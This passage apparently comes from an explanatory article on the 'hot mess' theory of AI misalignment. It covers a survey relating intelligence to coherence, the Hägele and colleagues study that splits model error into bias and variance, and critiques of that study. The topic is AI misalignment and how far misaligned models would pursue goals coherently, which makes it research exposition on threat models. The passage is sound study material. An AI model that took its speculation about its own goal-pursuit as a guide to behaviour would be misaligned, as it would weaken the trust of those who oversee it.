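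Commenters on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the essay that reported the survey, raised further problems with it, the most basic being that the survey measured opinions about behaviour rather than behaviour itself. Simple things may also seem coherent just because they are easy to describe. One commenter imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. A thirsty rat might pull the lever and the tree won't, but people still find the tree easier to describe.

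The way institutions were selected for the list may make cleverness seem to reduce coherence, even if the two are unrelated among institutions as a whole. Suppose that half of all institutions are clever, and that half of the clever ones and half of the others are coherent. If an institution needs at least one of these qualities to become well known, then only half of the well-known clever institutions will be coherent, but all of the other well-known ones will be.

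Even if more intelligent people tend to be less coherent, they may still optimise strongly. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 100 that applies 30 per cent of it coherently would score 30, while one with a capability of 10 that applies 80 per cent would score only 8. A commenter gave the example of amoebas, which are perhaps more coherent than people but which a person can easily kill with bleach.

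### Measuring the inconsistency of errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the judges with measurements of AI models. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the error of the model's average answer, so it is large when the model keeps making the same mistake. Variance is how much the separate answers differ from that average. They then calculated

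error-incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance).

For example, suppose the right answer to a question is A and the model chooses B whenever it is wrong. We can write each answer as a pair of numbers, (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, and define the error as the squared distance from the right answer. A wrong answer then has an error of 2. If the model is wrong a fraction p of the time, its average error is 2p, its bias² is 2p² and its variance is 2p(1 − p).

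| How often the model is wrong | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One time in ten | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

In this simple case, error-incoherence equals the share of right answers, so the best model has the highest score. Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but found similar patterns with squared distances.

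The researchers tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Hard questions need more reasoning, so the researchers controlled for difficulty by also comparing long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but more of their error came from variance.

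The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though these results were noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks did this better, but bias fell faster than variance as size increased, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

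Averaging several attempts at a question divided the variance by the number of attempts. If bias² and variance were both 0.5, averaging five attempts would cut the variance to 0.1 and error-incoherence from 0.5 to about 0.17. Hägele and colleagues point out that this is impractical for actions in the world because they usually can't be undone. People have the same difficulty with decisions such as choosing a career, which they can't repeat many times and average.

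The blogger RobertM objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that this measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model that rarely errs can score close to 1, as in the last row of the table, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0. RobertM also argues that in most cases larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. One of the researchers conceded in reply that the word had caused confusion, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would describe the measurement better. A commenter added that good players of some games have to vary their moves at random, which the measure could count as noise.

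In a longer reply, Sohl-Dickstein agreed that parts of the blog post announcing the research were sloppy, and revised the post. He accepted that the relationship with model size is complicated but defended the finding about longer tasks as extremely robust. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts that finding but doubts that it reveals anything about the models. For many questions, a short plausible argument can support only one or two of the answers, while a long one can support more. Longer attempts would then vary more for anyone, including a person taking the same exam.

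Some of RobertM's readers also separated two ideas that the survey's instructions had combined. An agent may be hard to describe with one goal because it has many complicated aims, or because its aims defeat one another. A baby has only a few possible actions and uses them mostly to get food and sleep, so it seems very coherent. An adult who takes up acrobatics, unrelated to anything else they do, is harder to describe this way, even though the new hobby doesn't undermine their other aims. Someone who makes the same resolution every January and abandons it every February, without ever trying a different approach, is clearly defeating their own aims. Intelligence could easily give people more aims while also helping them notice their failed resolutions, and a single ranking by coherence can't separate these two effects.
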